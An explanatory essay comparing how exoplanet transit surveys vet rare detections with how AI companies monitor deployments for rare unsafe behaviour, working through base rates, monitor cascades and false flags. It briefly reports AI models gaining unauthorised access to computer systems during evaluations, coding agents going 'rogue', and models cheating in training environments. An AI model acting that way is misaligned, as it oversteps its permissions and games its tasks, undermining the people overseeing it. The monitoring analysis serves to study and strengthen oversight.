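# Vetting Planet Transits as a Model for Monitoring AI Deployments for Rare Unsafe Behaviour

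## Why rare events are hard to flag

A transit survey is a search for planets around other stars. A telescope repeatedly measures the brightness of many thousands of stars, and software searches the measurements for a slight, recurring dimming that could mean a planet is passing in front of its star. Few stars show such a dimming, many other things produce a similar signal, and astronomers need scarce telescope time to find out which signals come from planets.

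Companies that run large language models face a similar task. A monitor is a model or classifier that scores AI traffic for signs of unsafe behaviour. It scores millions of exchanges, nearly all of them harmless, and passes the suspicious ones to people who have time to review only a few. An item that scores above the monitor's threshold is called a flag. Astronomers have spent more than two decades learning to sort their detections and measure their own mistakes, so their procedures could serve as a model for AI monitoring. No published work appears to compare the two fields in full, so most of the parallels between them are inferences from separate literatures.

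The arithmetic, at least, is common to both. When real events are rare enough, even an accurate detector produces mostly false detections.

### What a transit is

A transit is the slight dimming of a star when a planet passes in front of it. In the star's light curve, a record of its brightness over time, a transit appears as a dip that repeats once per orbit. The depth of the dip is roughly the fraction of the star's disc that the planet covers, which is the square of the ratio of the planet's radius to the star's. Jupiter is about a tenth as wide as the Sun, so a distant observer would see it block about 1% of the Sun's light. Earth would block about 84 parts per million for about thirteen hours once a year.

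Most planets never transit as seen from Earth, because the orbit has to lie almost edge-on to the line of sight. A planet on a circular orbit of radius *a* passes within a distance *a* cos *i* of the centre of the star's disc, where *i* is the angle between the line of sight and the axis of the orbit. It crosses the disc only if that distance is smaller than the star's radius, *R*. Orbits point in random directions, so every value of cos *i* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the chance of a transit is *R*/*a*. That chance is about 1 in 215 for a twin of Earth around a twin of the Sun, and about 9% for a giant planet twenty times closer in. *Transit Photometry as an Exoplanet Discovery Method* (2018) gives a fuller formula that also allows for grazing transits, and describes this geometry as the method's main handicap, since most planetary systems will show no transit.

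Surveys make up for the poor odds by watching many stars. NASA's Kepler space telescope, launched in 2009, observed a single field for four years and recorded the brightness of about 200,000 stars, some 160,000 at a time, every 29.4 minutes. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (Thompson, Coughlin et al., 2017) presents the catalogue from the final search of those data. It lists 8,054 objects of interest, of which 4,034 are candidates, or roughly one for every fifty stars. A candidate is a detection that has passed vetting (the tests that sort detections into candidates and rejects) but that nobody has yet confirmed.

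### What else dims a star

Some dips are what astronomers call false alarms, produced by noise, the instrument or the star's ordinary variability rather than by an eclipse or transit. For a typical Sun-like star of the twelfth magnitude, Kepler's noise was about 30 parts per million, which is large compared with the 84 parts per million of an Earth-like dip. Its planners had expected 20, and most of the noise came from the stars. The spacecraft also contributed. Thompson and colleagues list focus changes as temperatures shifted, signals from the detector's electronics, noise from solar flares, and pixels that changed their sensitivity after a high-energy particle hit them. Over four years and 200,000 stars, a few such glitches will sometimes fall at equal intervals and resemble a small planet on a long orbit. Most of the weak, long-period detections in the Kepler data had instrumental causes.

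Other dips are astrophysical false positives, which are real eclipses or transits caused by something other than a planet crossing the target star. *A New Yield Simulator for Transiting Planets and False Positives* (2016) ranks eclipsing binaries, pairs of stars that pass in front of each other, as their most common source in wide-field surveys. Evans and Sackett (2010), in *An a priori investigation of astrophysical false positives*, modelled ground-based searches for hot Jupiters, giant planets very close to their stars, and found that three arrangements produce most of these false positives. Two ordinary stars may only graze each other as they pass, so that the eclipse is shallow. One star of the pair may be much smaller than its partner. Or the pair may sit behind an unrelated star that is much brighter. In the last arrangement, if the eclipsing pair supplies 2% of the light that falls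 on a pixel, and its own light halves during an eclipse, the pixel dims by 1%, just as it would for a Jupiter-sized planet. Kepler's pixels were nearly four arcseconds wide, so one pixel could easily include light from unrelated stars.

The ratio of these look-alikes to planets depends on the survey. Evans and Sackett found about ten false detections per planet in shallow ground-based surveys, in line with what observers commonly reported, and only one or two per planet in a simulated deep survey. Kepler's false-positive rate was much lower. *The contribution of secondary eclipses as astrophysical false positives* (Santerne, 2013) raised the estimate of Kepler's overall rate from 9.4% to 11.3% by including systems that the earlier estimate had left out, whose tilt and orbit hide one of the two eclipses and show only the fainter one. This small correction came four years after launch.

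A dip in a star's brightness cannot by itself prove that a planet caused it, because the dip's depth depends on the relative sizes of the two objects, not their masses. The smallest stars are about as wide as Jupiter but have about eighty times its mass, so a small star can cause a dip like a giant planet's. *Transit Photometry as an Exoplanet Discovery Method* explains that confirmation (establishing by independent evidence that a candidate is real) has traditionally meant measuring the planet's mass from the motion it causes in its star. This requires follow-up (further observation of a single candidate) with other telescopes. For most Kepler candidates, even follow-up cannot show whether the planet is real, because the stars are too dim and the planets too small.

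### What an AI monitor watches

An AI monitor examines a record of words and actions instead of a light curve. For a chatbot, this record is a conversation. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own by running commands, editing files or calling other software, and its record is called a trajectory, the full sequence of steps it took.

Among other things, such monitors look for misuse by people, such as requests for help with malware or a weapon. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of classifiers, which are versions of the company's Claude models, that each look for one type of policy violation during the conversation. Together they have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) without using too much computing power or acting against harmless users. Some misuse can't be seen in any single exchange. For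 example, an automated influence operation may consist of posts that each look innocent, so Anthropic also summarizes conversations and searches the summaries for patterns across an account.

The other target is misbehaviour by the model. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models work as monitors, covers breaches of safety rules and permissions, sycophancy and bias, and specification gaming (satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose). Such behaviour also occurs outside test sets. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*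 (2026) explains that each step a long-running agent takes can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve, so OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it grows.

Different people review flags in different settings. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others go to a small team trained in the company's usage policies. The team can ban accounts, and the company may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents instead pauses the session and alerts the person who started the agent, who can resume the session if the alarm was false. Businesses in regulated industries often cannot let outsiders see their records, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*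 describes a service that sends flags directly to the customer's own staff. Anthropic keeps people involved because a person can confirm real misuse and clear false positives.

The astronomers' division of false detections seems to carry over to AI monitoring, though this is an inference and neither field has drawn the parallel. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. In live traffic, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. These flags resemble false alarms in a light curve, which have nothing behind them. The classifier also flagged deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's own red team, staff who test the company's systems by attacking them and who did not know the classifier was running. These flags are more like eclipsing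 binaries, because the content was exactly what the classifier should catch and only its origin was innocent. Anthropic counts them as true positives, which is fair as a check on the classifier, but someone searching for real attackers would still have had to work out who sent the prompts.

### Bayes' rule for rare events

Four quantities determine how useful a flag is. The base rate *b* is the share of all watched items that are real events. Completeness *C* (recall in machine learning) is the share of real events that a stage keeps. The false-flag rate *F* is the share of harmless items that the stage flags. Reliability *r* (precision in machine learning) is the share of flagged items that are real events. Here, reliability takes into account false flags of every kind.

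Out of *N* items, *bN* are real, and the stage flags *CbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are harmless, and the stage flags *F*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Dividing the real flags by all flags gives Bayes' rule for this case:

*r* = *Cb* / (*Cb* + *F*(1 − *b*))

The same rule is easier to use in the form of odds, the number of real items per harmless one:

*r* / (1 − *r*) = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *C* / *F*

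A flag thus multiplies the prior odds of unsafe behaviour by the ratio of the monitor's completeness to its false-flag rate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* scores monitors by a miss rate, which is 1 − *C*, and a "false alarm rate", which is *F* and so covers more than what astronomers call false alarms. Neither rate includes the base rate, so good scores on both don't establish whether most flags will be right in use.

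*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for the formula. Its benchmark contains trajectories of coding agents, some of which go "rogue", meaning that the agent departs from its authorised task in a way that does or risks harm. One of the monitors tested, a language model that judges each step in context, caught 95.4% of the rogue trajectories in a balanced test and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the clean ones, so its ratio *C*/*F* is about 17. *StepShield* calculates that 60% of this monitor's flags would be right in a larger collection where 8.1% of trajectories are rogue. Extending this calculation to lower base rates gives 15% at a base rate of 1%, and 0.17% at a base rate of 0.01%. At one in a million, a reviewer would go through some 59,000 flags for each real case. The monitor ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and by now dated model. With OpenAI's stronger o4-mini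 in its place, the false-flag rate fell to 0.9%, though completeness also fell. At one in a million, that still leaves about 10,000 flags per real case.

Rates as low as these are realistic for some categories. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thinking. These are signs of distress, not misuse, but they suggest how rare a serious category can be in ordinary traffic. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

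Psychologists call neglecting this effect the base-rate fallacy, and some AI benchmarks are now designed to avoid it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether a model can foresee an unethical action before it happens, reports precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. It sets thresholds of at most 25% for the miss rate and at least 70% for precision, calls them lenient, and finds no model that meets both. In the odds form, 70% precision at that base rate requires a *C*/*F* of about 27. At a base rate of one in a million, a monitor with that ratio would raise about 37,000 false flags for every real case it caught.

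The same problem arises in checking the references in scientific papers. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests language models on this task and finds that at a 2% base rate, about 24 of every 25 entries flagged by GPT-5.1 are false alarms. More encouragingly, it notes that a change in base rate alters the tools' reliability but not their ranking, because completeness and false-flag rate do not depend on how common bad references are.

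That holds as long as the harmless items stay the same in kind, but they often change. The *StepShield* judge wrongly flagged 5.6% of one set of clean trajectories but 36.4% of another, which Felicia and colleagues had generated from different templates. Small tests also cannot reveal low false-flag rates. In preliminary testing on several hundred synthetic prompts, the nuclear classifier detected 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false positives. If 300 of those prompts were harmless, that result would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-flag rate of 1%, or a million false flags a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. Anthropic did find false flags when it ran the classifier on real users' conversations.

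### A cascade worked through

No single monitor can raise the odds of harm in a flagged conversation by enough, so companies chain several together in a cascade. Monitors that need little compute check every conversation, and those that need more check only what an earlier stage has flagged. The numbers in the following example are invented. A service handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, so the base rate is one in a million.

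Stage one is a small classifier that keeps 95% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones. It leaves 95 real cases among about 1,000,000 false flags, even though it is a good classifier by most standards. Stage two, a larger model, keeps 90% of those real cases and 0.5% of the false flags, which leaves about 86 real cases and 5,000 false flags. (Astronomers call the share of false detections that vetting removes its effectiveness, which is 99.5% for stage two.) Stage three, which is slower and uses more context, keeps 80% of the remaining real cases and 5% of the remaining false flags. About 68 real cases and 250 false flags then reach human reviewers.

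| Point in the cascade | Real cases | False flags, independent errors | Reliability | False flags, shared errors | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After stage one | 95 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| After stage two | 86 | 5,000 | 1.7% | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| After stage three | 68 | 250 | 21% | 5,000 | 1.3% |

The three stages multiply the odds that a flagged conversation is harmful by 95, 180 and 16, or about 270,000 times in all. This raises the odds from one in a million to roughly one real case for every four false flags. At this reliability of 21%, reviewers find something real in about one of every five cases they open. Together, the stages also discarded 32 harmful conversations.

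The right-hand columns of the table differ in one assumption, which is that stage two shares many of stage one's mistakes, perhaps because both models were trained on similar examples and wrongly flag the same heated but innocent talk. Stage two now keeps 10% of the false flags it receives instead of 0.5%, or about 100,000. Stage three reduces these to about 5,000, and reliability falls to 1.3%. If each flag takes a reviewer ten minutes, the daily workload rises from 53 hours to about 845.

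Testing stage two on its own could easily fail to reveal the difference, because it might flag 0.5% of a random sample of harmless conversations under either assumption. In service, stage two receives the million harmless conversations that stage one wrongly flagged, not a random sample, so its false-flag rate on those conversations is what matters.

### Errors that differ

A second stage is therefore useful only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the stage before. *StepShield* describes a cascade that raised more false alarms than one of its parts did alone. A set of 847 pattern-matching rules examined every step, decided the cases where its confidence was high in either direction, and passed the rest to a language-model judge. The cascade wrongly flagged 44.4% of clean trajectories, compared with 5.6% for the judge alone and 77.8% for the rules alone. The rules could raise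 an alarm without the judge's review, so the judge could not correct their confident mistakes. In the invented cascade, an early stage cannot raise an alarm and can only drop an item or pass it on.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested the opposite arrangement, in which two monitors have to agree, on GPT-2 small, a very small and old language model, using a toy task about who receives an object in a sentence. A monitor that read the model's internal activity wrongly flagged 1% of prompts, rising to 4% when the wording changed. Requiring a hand-written sentence parser to agree removed every false flag. Munigety attributes this to the two monitors' errors being uncorrelated, but the parser made no false flags in that test, so requiring its agreement would have removed any other monitor's false flags too. In a follow-up calculation, Munigety assumed that the parser failed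 on 5% of queries. The pair then missed real errors that the first monitor would have caught alone, and the single monitor was cheaper under the assumed costs.

In Anthropic's nuclear case, the errors differed because the later step had extra evidence. The classifier had flagged the conversations about the news one at a time. The later step reviewed flagged conversations in groups, and the added context showed that the ones about the news were harmless. Anthropic gives no rates for this step, so how much it reduced false flags is unknown, but the arithmetic shows that this kind of extra evidence is needed. Transit surveys also rely heavily on extra evidence. A sharp image can show a neighbouring star that the light curve hides, and a spectrum can show a companion far too heavy to be a planet.

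### Where the workload comes from

Harmless traffic sets the workload in a cascade. If all 100 harmful conversations vanished from the example overnight, stage two would still receive a million items the next day and the reviewers would still receive 250. If the harmful conversations doubled, stage two would receive 95 more, which nobody would notice. It follows that reliability responds far more to the false-flag rate than to completeness. Perfect completeness at all three stages would raise it from 21% to 29%, while halving the false-flag rate of any one stage would raise it to 35%. (Completeness matters for its own sake, of course, since each miss is a harmful conversation that no reviewer sees.)

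Felicia and colleagues observed the same insensitivity in their cascade. When they raised the share of rogue trajectories from 1% to 20%, the fraction of steps that the pattern rules escalated to the judge rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%. They explain that the complexity of the harmless trajectories determines the escalation rate. The figures count steps, and a rogue trajectory in this benchmark always begins with harmless ones, which probably reduces the effect somewhat. They present the result as good news because the cascade saves about three quarters of the judge's cost regardless of the threat. It also means that operators can learn almost nothing about how much is going wrong from the volume of escalations.

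Base rates in deployment are far below the range they tested. Their lowest setting, 1%, is 20 to 100 times the rates that OpenAI estimated for messages with signs of suicidal thinking or of psychosis and mania, and 10,000 times the rate in the worked example. They call their main setting of 8.1% conservative because earlier agent benchmarks report failure rates of 24% and more, but such benchmarks are largely designed to provoke failures. Extending their escalation figures in a straight line suggests that the cascade would escalate about 25% of trajectories even if none were rogue. At realistic rates, nearly everything it escalated would therefore be harmless.

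The people who review flags also make errors. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find tasks that reward cheating in its models' training environments. It found that reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. These flags concerned training tasks, not live conversations, and Anthropic does not say whether seeing many false flags had made reviewers quicker to dismiss correct ones. It does report that by spring 2026 problems were arriving faster than its staff could filter or fix them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

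## Detecting and vetting signals in a transit survey

Transit surveys also work as cascades, and the first stage is an automatic search of every light curve. The stages are easiest to follow in Kepler's final catalogue, DR25 (Data Release 25), because Thompson and colleagues published their vetting software and the measurements behind each decision.

### How the search works

A small planet's dip is usually too shallow to stand out from the noise, so the search combines many dips. It cuts the light curve into pieces as long as a trial period, such as 10 days, and lays them on top of one another, which astronomers call folding. If a planet orbits every 10 days, its dips line up and reinforce each other while the noise partly cancels. At a wrong period, the dips fall in different places and fade into the noise. The search repeats this for a fine grid of periods, starting times and dip durations,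 and keeps the combination that gives the strongest signal.

*Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps around this search. Kepler's software added up the light from the pixels around each star and corrected for disturbances from the spacecraft. It then removed regular oscillations and outliers from each light curve and rescaled the noise so that slow and fast variations counted equally. When the search found a strong enough signal, the software removed the dips belonging to that signal and searched the remaining data again, up to a limit of ten signals per star.

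The single event statistic (SES) is the signal-to-noise ratio of one dip, and the multiple event statistic (MES) is the combined signal-to-noise strength of all the dips. For *N* dips of equal strength,

MES = √*N* × SES

A periodic signal becomes a threshold crossing event (TCE) if it has at least three dips and an MES above 7.1σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A TCE is a detection that has not yet been vetted. Three equal dips need an SES of about 4.1 each to qualify. If the noise over the length of a transit is 30 parts per million, an Earth-like dip of 84 parts per million has an SES of 2.8, and four such dips in four years reach an MES of only 5.6. With the 20 parts per million of noise that Kepler's planners had expected, three dips would have been enough.

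### Why the threshold is so high

A threshold of 7.1σ would be far too strict for a single measurement, but the search makes a huge number of them. A rough count gives an idea of how many. In a light curve folded at period *P*, a dip of duration *τ* can sit in about *P*/*τ* separate places. Two trial periods give different results once their dips drift apart by about *τ* over the whole observing time *T*, which happens when the periods differ by about *τP*/*T*. Adding up the possible places over all distinct periods, up to a longest period *L*, gives

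independent tests per star ≈ *T* × *L* / *τ*²

Kepler observed for about 1,460 days, so the longest orbital period that allows three transits is half that. A transit on a long orbit lasts around ten hours. These values give about 6 million tests per star, or 1.2 trillion for the 198,709 stars in the search. Purely Gaussian noise, with no glitches, exceeds 7.1σ about once in 1.6 trillion tests, so it should cause about one false detection, or none, in the entire survey. At a threshold of 6σ, it would cause about 1,200.

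### What real noise produced

Real noise has glitches, and the DR25 search returned 34,032 TCEs. The team set aside 1,498 of these because they existed only due to a software bug, which let through three-dip signals that an automatic check should have stopped. Vetting reduced the other 32,534 to 8,054 objects of interest, most of which look like a transit or an eclipse, and 4,034 of those became candidates. About seven of every eight vetted TCEs were therefore rejected.

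The false alarms cluster at particular periods. Below about ten days, most come from stars that pulsate or have spots, and from pairs of stars that touch or nearly touch. The long-period ones are mostly instrumental, with a large spike at 372 days, the time Kepler took to orbit the Sun. Kepler rolled to a new orientation about every 90 days, so each star's light returned to the same detector once per orbit. Some detectors had strong electronic noise, and a star whose light fell on one of them could seem to dim every 372 days.

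The team had also chosen to admit more false alarms than in earlier searches so that it would lose fewer planets. For DR25 it dropped one of the automatic checks that a signal had to pass to be recorded as a TCE, loosened others, and relied on vetting to remove the extra false alarms.

### Signs of a second star

A program called the Robovetter did that vetting. It applied fixed tests and, with a few exceptions, rejected any TCE that failed one of them. Many of the tests ran on two versions of the light curve, cleaned in different ways, and a TCE that failed on either version failed the test.

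Several tests look for eclipsing binaries. Two stars that orbit each other usually eclipse twice per orbit, and if the eclipses are evenly spaced and similar in depth, the search may take them for a single dip that repeats twice as often. The two eclipses are seldom exactly equal, though, so the dips alternate between slightly deeper and slightly shallower. The Robovetter measures the depth *d* of the odd-numbered and the even-numbered dips, each with an uncertainty *s*, and calculates

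|*d*(odd) − *d*(even)| / √(*s*(odd)² + *s*(even)²)

The Robovetter checks in two ways whether alternate dips differ in depth, which would suggest a pair of eclipsing stars rather than a planet. One method compares the median brightness near the middle of the dips, which resists outliers but misses small differences. The other fits the whole shape of the dip and detects small differences, but glitches easily distort the fit, so its threshold is at least ten times higher. The test runs only for periods up to 90 days. Just below that limit, the Robovetter wrongly rejects slightly more real planets than at other periods, probably because noise that varies between dips makes their depths look different. The test also can't detect a pair of identical stars, because their eclipses are equally deep.

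A secondary eclipse is a second, shallower dip elsewhere in the orbit. When a companion star passes behind its partner, the total light drops, but a planet usually gives off too little light for its disappearance to be measurable. The Robovetter slides the shape of the main dip along the folded light curve to find the next strongest dip. It treats that dip as a secondary eclipse if it stands out from the noise, the third-strongest dip and the strongest brightening.

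Hot Jupiters complicate this test because they can reflect or emit enough light to produce a small secondary eclipse of their own. If reflection alone causes a secondary eclipse of depth *δ*, a planet of radius *r* at distance *a* from its star must have an albedo (the share of light it reflects) of

*A* = *δ* × (*a*/*r*)²

For a planet the size of Jupiter at a twentieth of the Earth's distance from the Sun, a secondary eclipse about 90 parts per million deep requires an albedo of 1. A deeper one would mean the planet reflected more light than it received. The Robovetter therefore keeps a candidate if the required albedo is below 1, the secondary eclipse is less than a tenth as deep as the main dip, and the planet meets further limits on its size and on how near the edge of the star it crosses. It could still reject two planets as a binary if one's period were exactly twice the other's. Thompson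 and colleagues accept this risk because such exact ratios seem extremely rare.

Some binaries show only one eclipse per orbit, because the companion is too faint or the stars line up only once. For many of these, the only clues are the shape and depth of the dip. A small planet that passes fully in front of its star produces a dip with a nearly flat bottom, while a star that grazes the edge of its partner produces a V-shaped one. The Robovetter adds the ratio of the two radii to the impact parameter, which is the companion's closest distance from the centre of the star's disc, measured in stellar radii. If the sum is above 1, the companion never lies entirely in front of the star. The Robovetter rejects anything above 1.04, including real planets that graze their stars. *LEO-Vetter* (Kunimoto, Bryson and colleagues, 2025) adapted the Robovetter's tests to NASA's TESS satellite and raised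 this limit to 1.5 to avoid losing giant planets, especially around small stars.

### Light from the wrong star

A dip can also come from a neighbouring star whose light spills into the target's pixels. To find the source, Kepler's software subtracted the average image during the dips from the average image just before and after. Stars that stayed constant cancel out, and the star that dimmed remains as a bright spot. If this spot lies more than 1.5 pixels from the target in at least two thirds of the usable images, the Robovetter rejects the TCE. For closer neighbours, it fits the spot's position more precisely and can act on a shift of one or two arcseconds.

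The test gives no result when the images contain several stars, because one star could be mistaken for another. This avoids rejecting real planets in crowded fields but lets some background binaries through. The test is harder to apply to TESS data because TESS's pixels are 21 arcseconds wide, compared with Kepler's four. LEO-Vetter, a program by Kunimoto and colleagues, rejects a signal only if the shift is more than 15 arcseconds.

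A related test looks for ghosts, which are faint, out-of-focus images that form when a bright star's light bounces between the detector and the lens in front of it. A ghost spreads over a wide area, so a dip it causes is as strong in the pixels around the target as in the target itself. Almost 10% of the DR25 TCEs (3,150) failed this test. They included three planets that astronomers had earlier accepted on statistical grounds (Kepler-367c, Kepler-1507b and Kepler-1561b), and Thompson and colleagues think those cases need another look.

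Light and electronic signals can travel much farther than a few pixels. Light from a bright star may reflect off the telescope's optics onto the opposite side of the field, or the star's signal may leak from one electronic channel to another. The contaminated star appears to dim with the same period and at the same moments as the true source. The Robovetter compared every TCE with all the others and with several catalogues of binaries and variable stars. It identified 1,859 TCEs as copies of another signal, including 106 that no other test had caught. In some matching pairs, neither star could be the source, given their brightness and separation, so the signal presumably came from a star that Kepler never recorded.

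### Signals that are only noise

The remaining tests reject false alarms. One reduces the folded dip to a few numbers that describe its shape and measures how far they are from those of known transits. About 59% of the TCEs failed this test, more than failed any other. A second shape test fits sine waves to the light curve, because a pulsating or spotted star brightens and dims smoothly, without the sudden start and end of a transit.

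The comparison with known transits also rejected Kepler-10b, a well-established rocky planet that orbits its star every 0.84 days. The test worked as designed, but the software that removes a star's oscillations before the search had distorted the planet's strong, frequent dips so that they no longer looked like transits.

A planet blocks the same fraction of its star's light each time, so its dips should be equally strong. Three unrelated glitches that happen to fall at equal intervals usually differ in strength, and one is often much stronger than the others. For three equal dips, the strongest SES divided by the MES is 1/√3, or 0.58. At periods above 90 days, the Robovetter rejects a TCE if this ratio exceeds 0.8. With three dips and constant noise, the ratio reaches 0.8 when one dip is about 1.7 times as strong as each of the others. The Robovetter does not apply the test at shorter periods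 because a planet with many dips is likely to have one that coincides with a large glitch.

DR25 also introduced six tests that examine dips one at a time. They can discard a dip because it has too many missing data points, for example, or because a known artefact fits its shape better than a transit does. One of the tests, called Skye, counts how many long-period TCEs in the same region of the sky have a dip on the same day. If the average is *R* dips a day, Skye treats any day with more than *R* + 3√*R* as suspect and discards every dip on it, because planets around different stars transit independently. After these tests, a TCE must still have at least three good dips and an MES of at least 7.1, so a planet with only three dips can fail because of a single bad day. About 45% of TCEs failed this requirement.

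Finally, a transit should be unique in its light curve. If a star's folded light curve has many dips and bumps of similar strength, the one that crossed the threshold is probably the largest fluctuation. The Robovetter compares the main dip with the general noise, the third-strongest dip and the strongest brightening. It skips the second-strongest dip because that could be a secondary eclipse. For signals with five dips or fewer, another test called Chases searches the data around each dip for another feature of comparable strength. The team designed it to imitate the way people tend to trust a dip that stands out by eye. Kunimoto and colleagues warn that uniqueness tests can reject planets in resonant systems, where the planets' periods form simple ratios, because a second planet's dips may also line up in the folded light curve.

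### What the tests cost in real planets

The Kepler team measured how many planets the tests wrongly reject by adding artificial transits to real data and vetting them in the same way. Christiansen and colleagues found that the test for periods matching other signals rejected about 0.05% of these injected planets, tests for stellar eclipses about 1.3%, and tests for noise (signals that do not look like transits) about 12%. The boundary between the last two groups is not sharp, because Christiansen and colleagues count the consistency of the dips among the eclipse tests, while Thompson and colleagues count it among the noise tests.

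The difference probably comes from the kind of evidence each test uses. A real planet almost never shares both its period and its timing with another source, so a match is strong evidence that the signal is not a planet. Eclipse tests also look for a specific feature that most planets lack. Tests for noise require a weak signal to resemble a transit closely enough, and a small planet with three noisy dips may fail them. The 12% overstates the loss for a typical Kepler planet, though, because the team deliberately injected many weak signals with long periods, which are the hardest to vet.

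The Robovetter rejected 44 of the catalogue's 2,279 confirmed planets, or just under 2%. Careful inspection showed that the vast majority of these rejections were wrong. It had rejected half of the 44 as noise and 16 as stellar eclipses. It also passed 106 of 2,713 signals that astronomers had certified as false positives. Many of the 106 were binaries, some of which astronomers had identified only by measuring their masses with another telescope, and others were background stars in crowded fields.

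Kunimoto and colleagues applied LEO-Vetter to detections from TESS and to 62,410 injected planets that the search had recovered, and published the losses for each test separately. The table lists some of the tests.

| LEO-Vetter test | Share of TESS detections that fail | Share of injected planets that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Odd and even dips differ | 17.4% | 1.65% |
| Secondary eclipse | 4.0% | 0.12% |
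| V-shaped dip | 0.5% | 0.23% |
| Dips vary too much in strength | 63.1% | 0.58% |
| One dip dominates | 39.8% | 0.29% |
| Not unique in the folded light curve | 25.2% | 0.29% |
| Rival features near the dips | 31.6% | 1.42% |
| Too few good individual dips | 51.0% | 3.27% |
| Any test of the light curve, including those not listed | 98.2% | 9.00% |

Summed over all 17 light-curve tests, failures average 4.3 per rejected TESS detection and 1.3 per rejected injected planet. Since every rejected planet failed at least one test, at least 70% of them must have failed exactly one. Rejecting a signal only after two failures would save those planets, but it would also admit every false detection that fails a single test, and the number of these can't be determined from the published totals. Planets are so rare among the detections that even a small share of the false detections could outnumber the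 planets saved.

### Why DR25 gave up "innocent until proven guilty"

Earlier Kepler catalogues kept a signal unless there was good evidence against it, a principle Thompson and colleagues call "innocent until proven guilty". This suited a search in which rejecting a real planet seemed worse than keeping a false one. It became a problem once the data covered enough time to search for orbits of a year or more. Instrumental noise then produced large numbers of weak signals that no single test could clearly refute, and many of the long-period candidates in an earlier catalogue were probably noise.

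Those candidates matter most for estimating how common Earth-like planets are, because so few real ones are detectable. Burke and colleagues found in 2015 that their estimate for small planets on Earth-like orbits around Sun-like stars changed by a factor of about ten, depending on whether a handful of candidates were real. For such an estimate, a catalogue with known losses is more useful than one that keeps nearly every planet along with an unknown amount of noise. Astronomers can correct for known losses by dividing the number of candidates by the completeness.

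DR25 therefore accepted what Thompson and colleagues call "collateral damage" among real planets. The team first let a computer adjust the thresholds of the main noise tests, using injected planets and simulated false alarms. With *C* for completeness, *E* for effectiveness and a target completeness *C*₀ of 0.8, the program minimised

√((1 − *E*)² + (*C* − *C*₀)²)

The best of 2,000 runs from random starting points kept 79.9% of the injected planets and removed 99.56% of the simulated false alarms. Most of the simulated signals were weak and had long periods, so the program's thresholds rejected many short-period planets, which make up much of the real catalogue. The team then adjusted the thresholds by hand, using confirmed planets and known false positives as a guide, and aimed to keep completeness above 70% at long periods. The final version kept 85.2% of the injected planets and removed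 99.6% of the simulated false alarms.

Even with this compromise, the Robovetter rejected 44 confirmed planets. Twelve of them failed the comparison with known transits, and all twelve had periods under 50 days, although the threshold for that comparison had been set to clean up the long-period part of the catalogue. For users with other priorities, the team published two alternative sets of thresholds, one that keeps more planets and one that removes more noise.

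### Vetting by eye

Individuals picked Kepler's first candidates by looking at light curves. Later, several people looked at each signal, then teams consulted a set of measurements, and finally the Robovetter applied rules to those measurements automatically. But people can bring in unusual evidence and recognise situations that no rule anticipated, and a team of scientists still examines individual cases for the list of certified false positives.

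The number of signals limits manual vetting. The Quick-Look Pipeline, one of the systems that process TESS data, makes light curves for about 20 million stars, but its operators vet signals from only the brightest 1.5 million or so because the rest would overwhelm them. Kunimoto and colleagues add that people tire, see patterns that are not there and judge subjectively.

Hand vetting also undermines later estimates of how common planets are, and more staff would not solve this. Astronomers making these estimates have to know what fraction of real planets the vetting rejects, which can depend on the period, the strength of the signal and the type of star. They can measure that fraction only by running the same procedure on a large set of signals whose nature they know. For DR25 this set contained about 45,000 injected planets and nearly 29,000 simulated false alarms, together more than twice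 the number of real TCEs. Reviewers could hardly have judged so many extra signals exactly as they had judged the real ones, and the team would have had to start again after every change to the rules. Christiansen and colleagues call removing people from the process the most important step towards measuring its completeness.

For the same reason, DR25 does not use high-resolution images, even though they can reveal close companion stars. These images existed for about 90% of Kepler's known objects of interest but not for stars without a detection, so using them could have biased estimates of how common planets are. DR25 did keep one partly manual step, in which the team barred 19 TCEs from becoming objects of interest. Most were duplicates of a signal that the search had found at several periods. The team did not repeat this step for the simulated signals.

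### Fixed rules

A rule-based vetter applies the same standard every time and records a reason for each rejection. Thompson and colleagues used these reasons to trace the loss of Kepler-10b to one test, and then to the software that had distorted the dips. Some of the measurements the Robovetter needs take weeks to compute, but the Robovetter itself runs in a few minutes, so the team could try many versions.

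LEO-Vetter applies this approach to a larger number of signals. Kunimoto and colleagues selected 198,640 M dwarfs, which are small, cool stars, and found light curves for 172,486 of them. Their search returned 18,424 detections with at least three dips and a signal-to-noise ratio above 9. Tests of the light curves rejected 17,895 as false alarms and another 204 as astrophysical false positives, which left 325. The test for a shift in position, which uses images, removed 153 more and left 172 candidates, fewer than 1% of the detections. This test comes last because downloading and comparing images takes much more time than testing a light curve.

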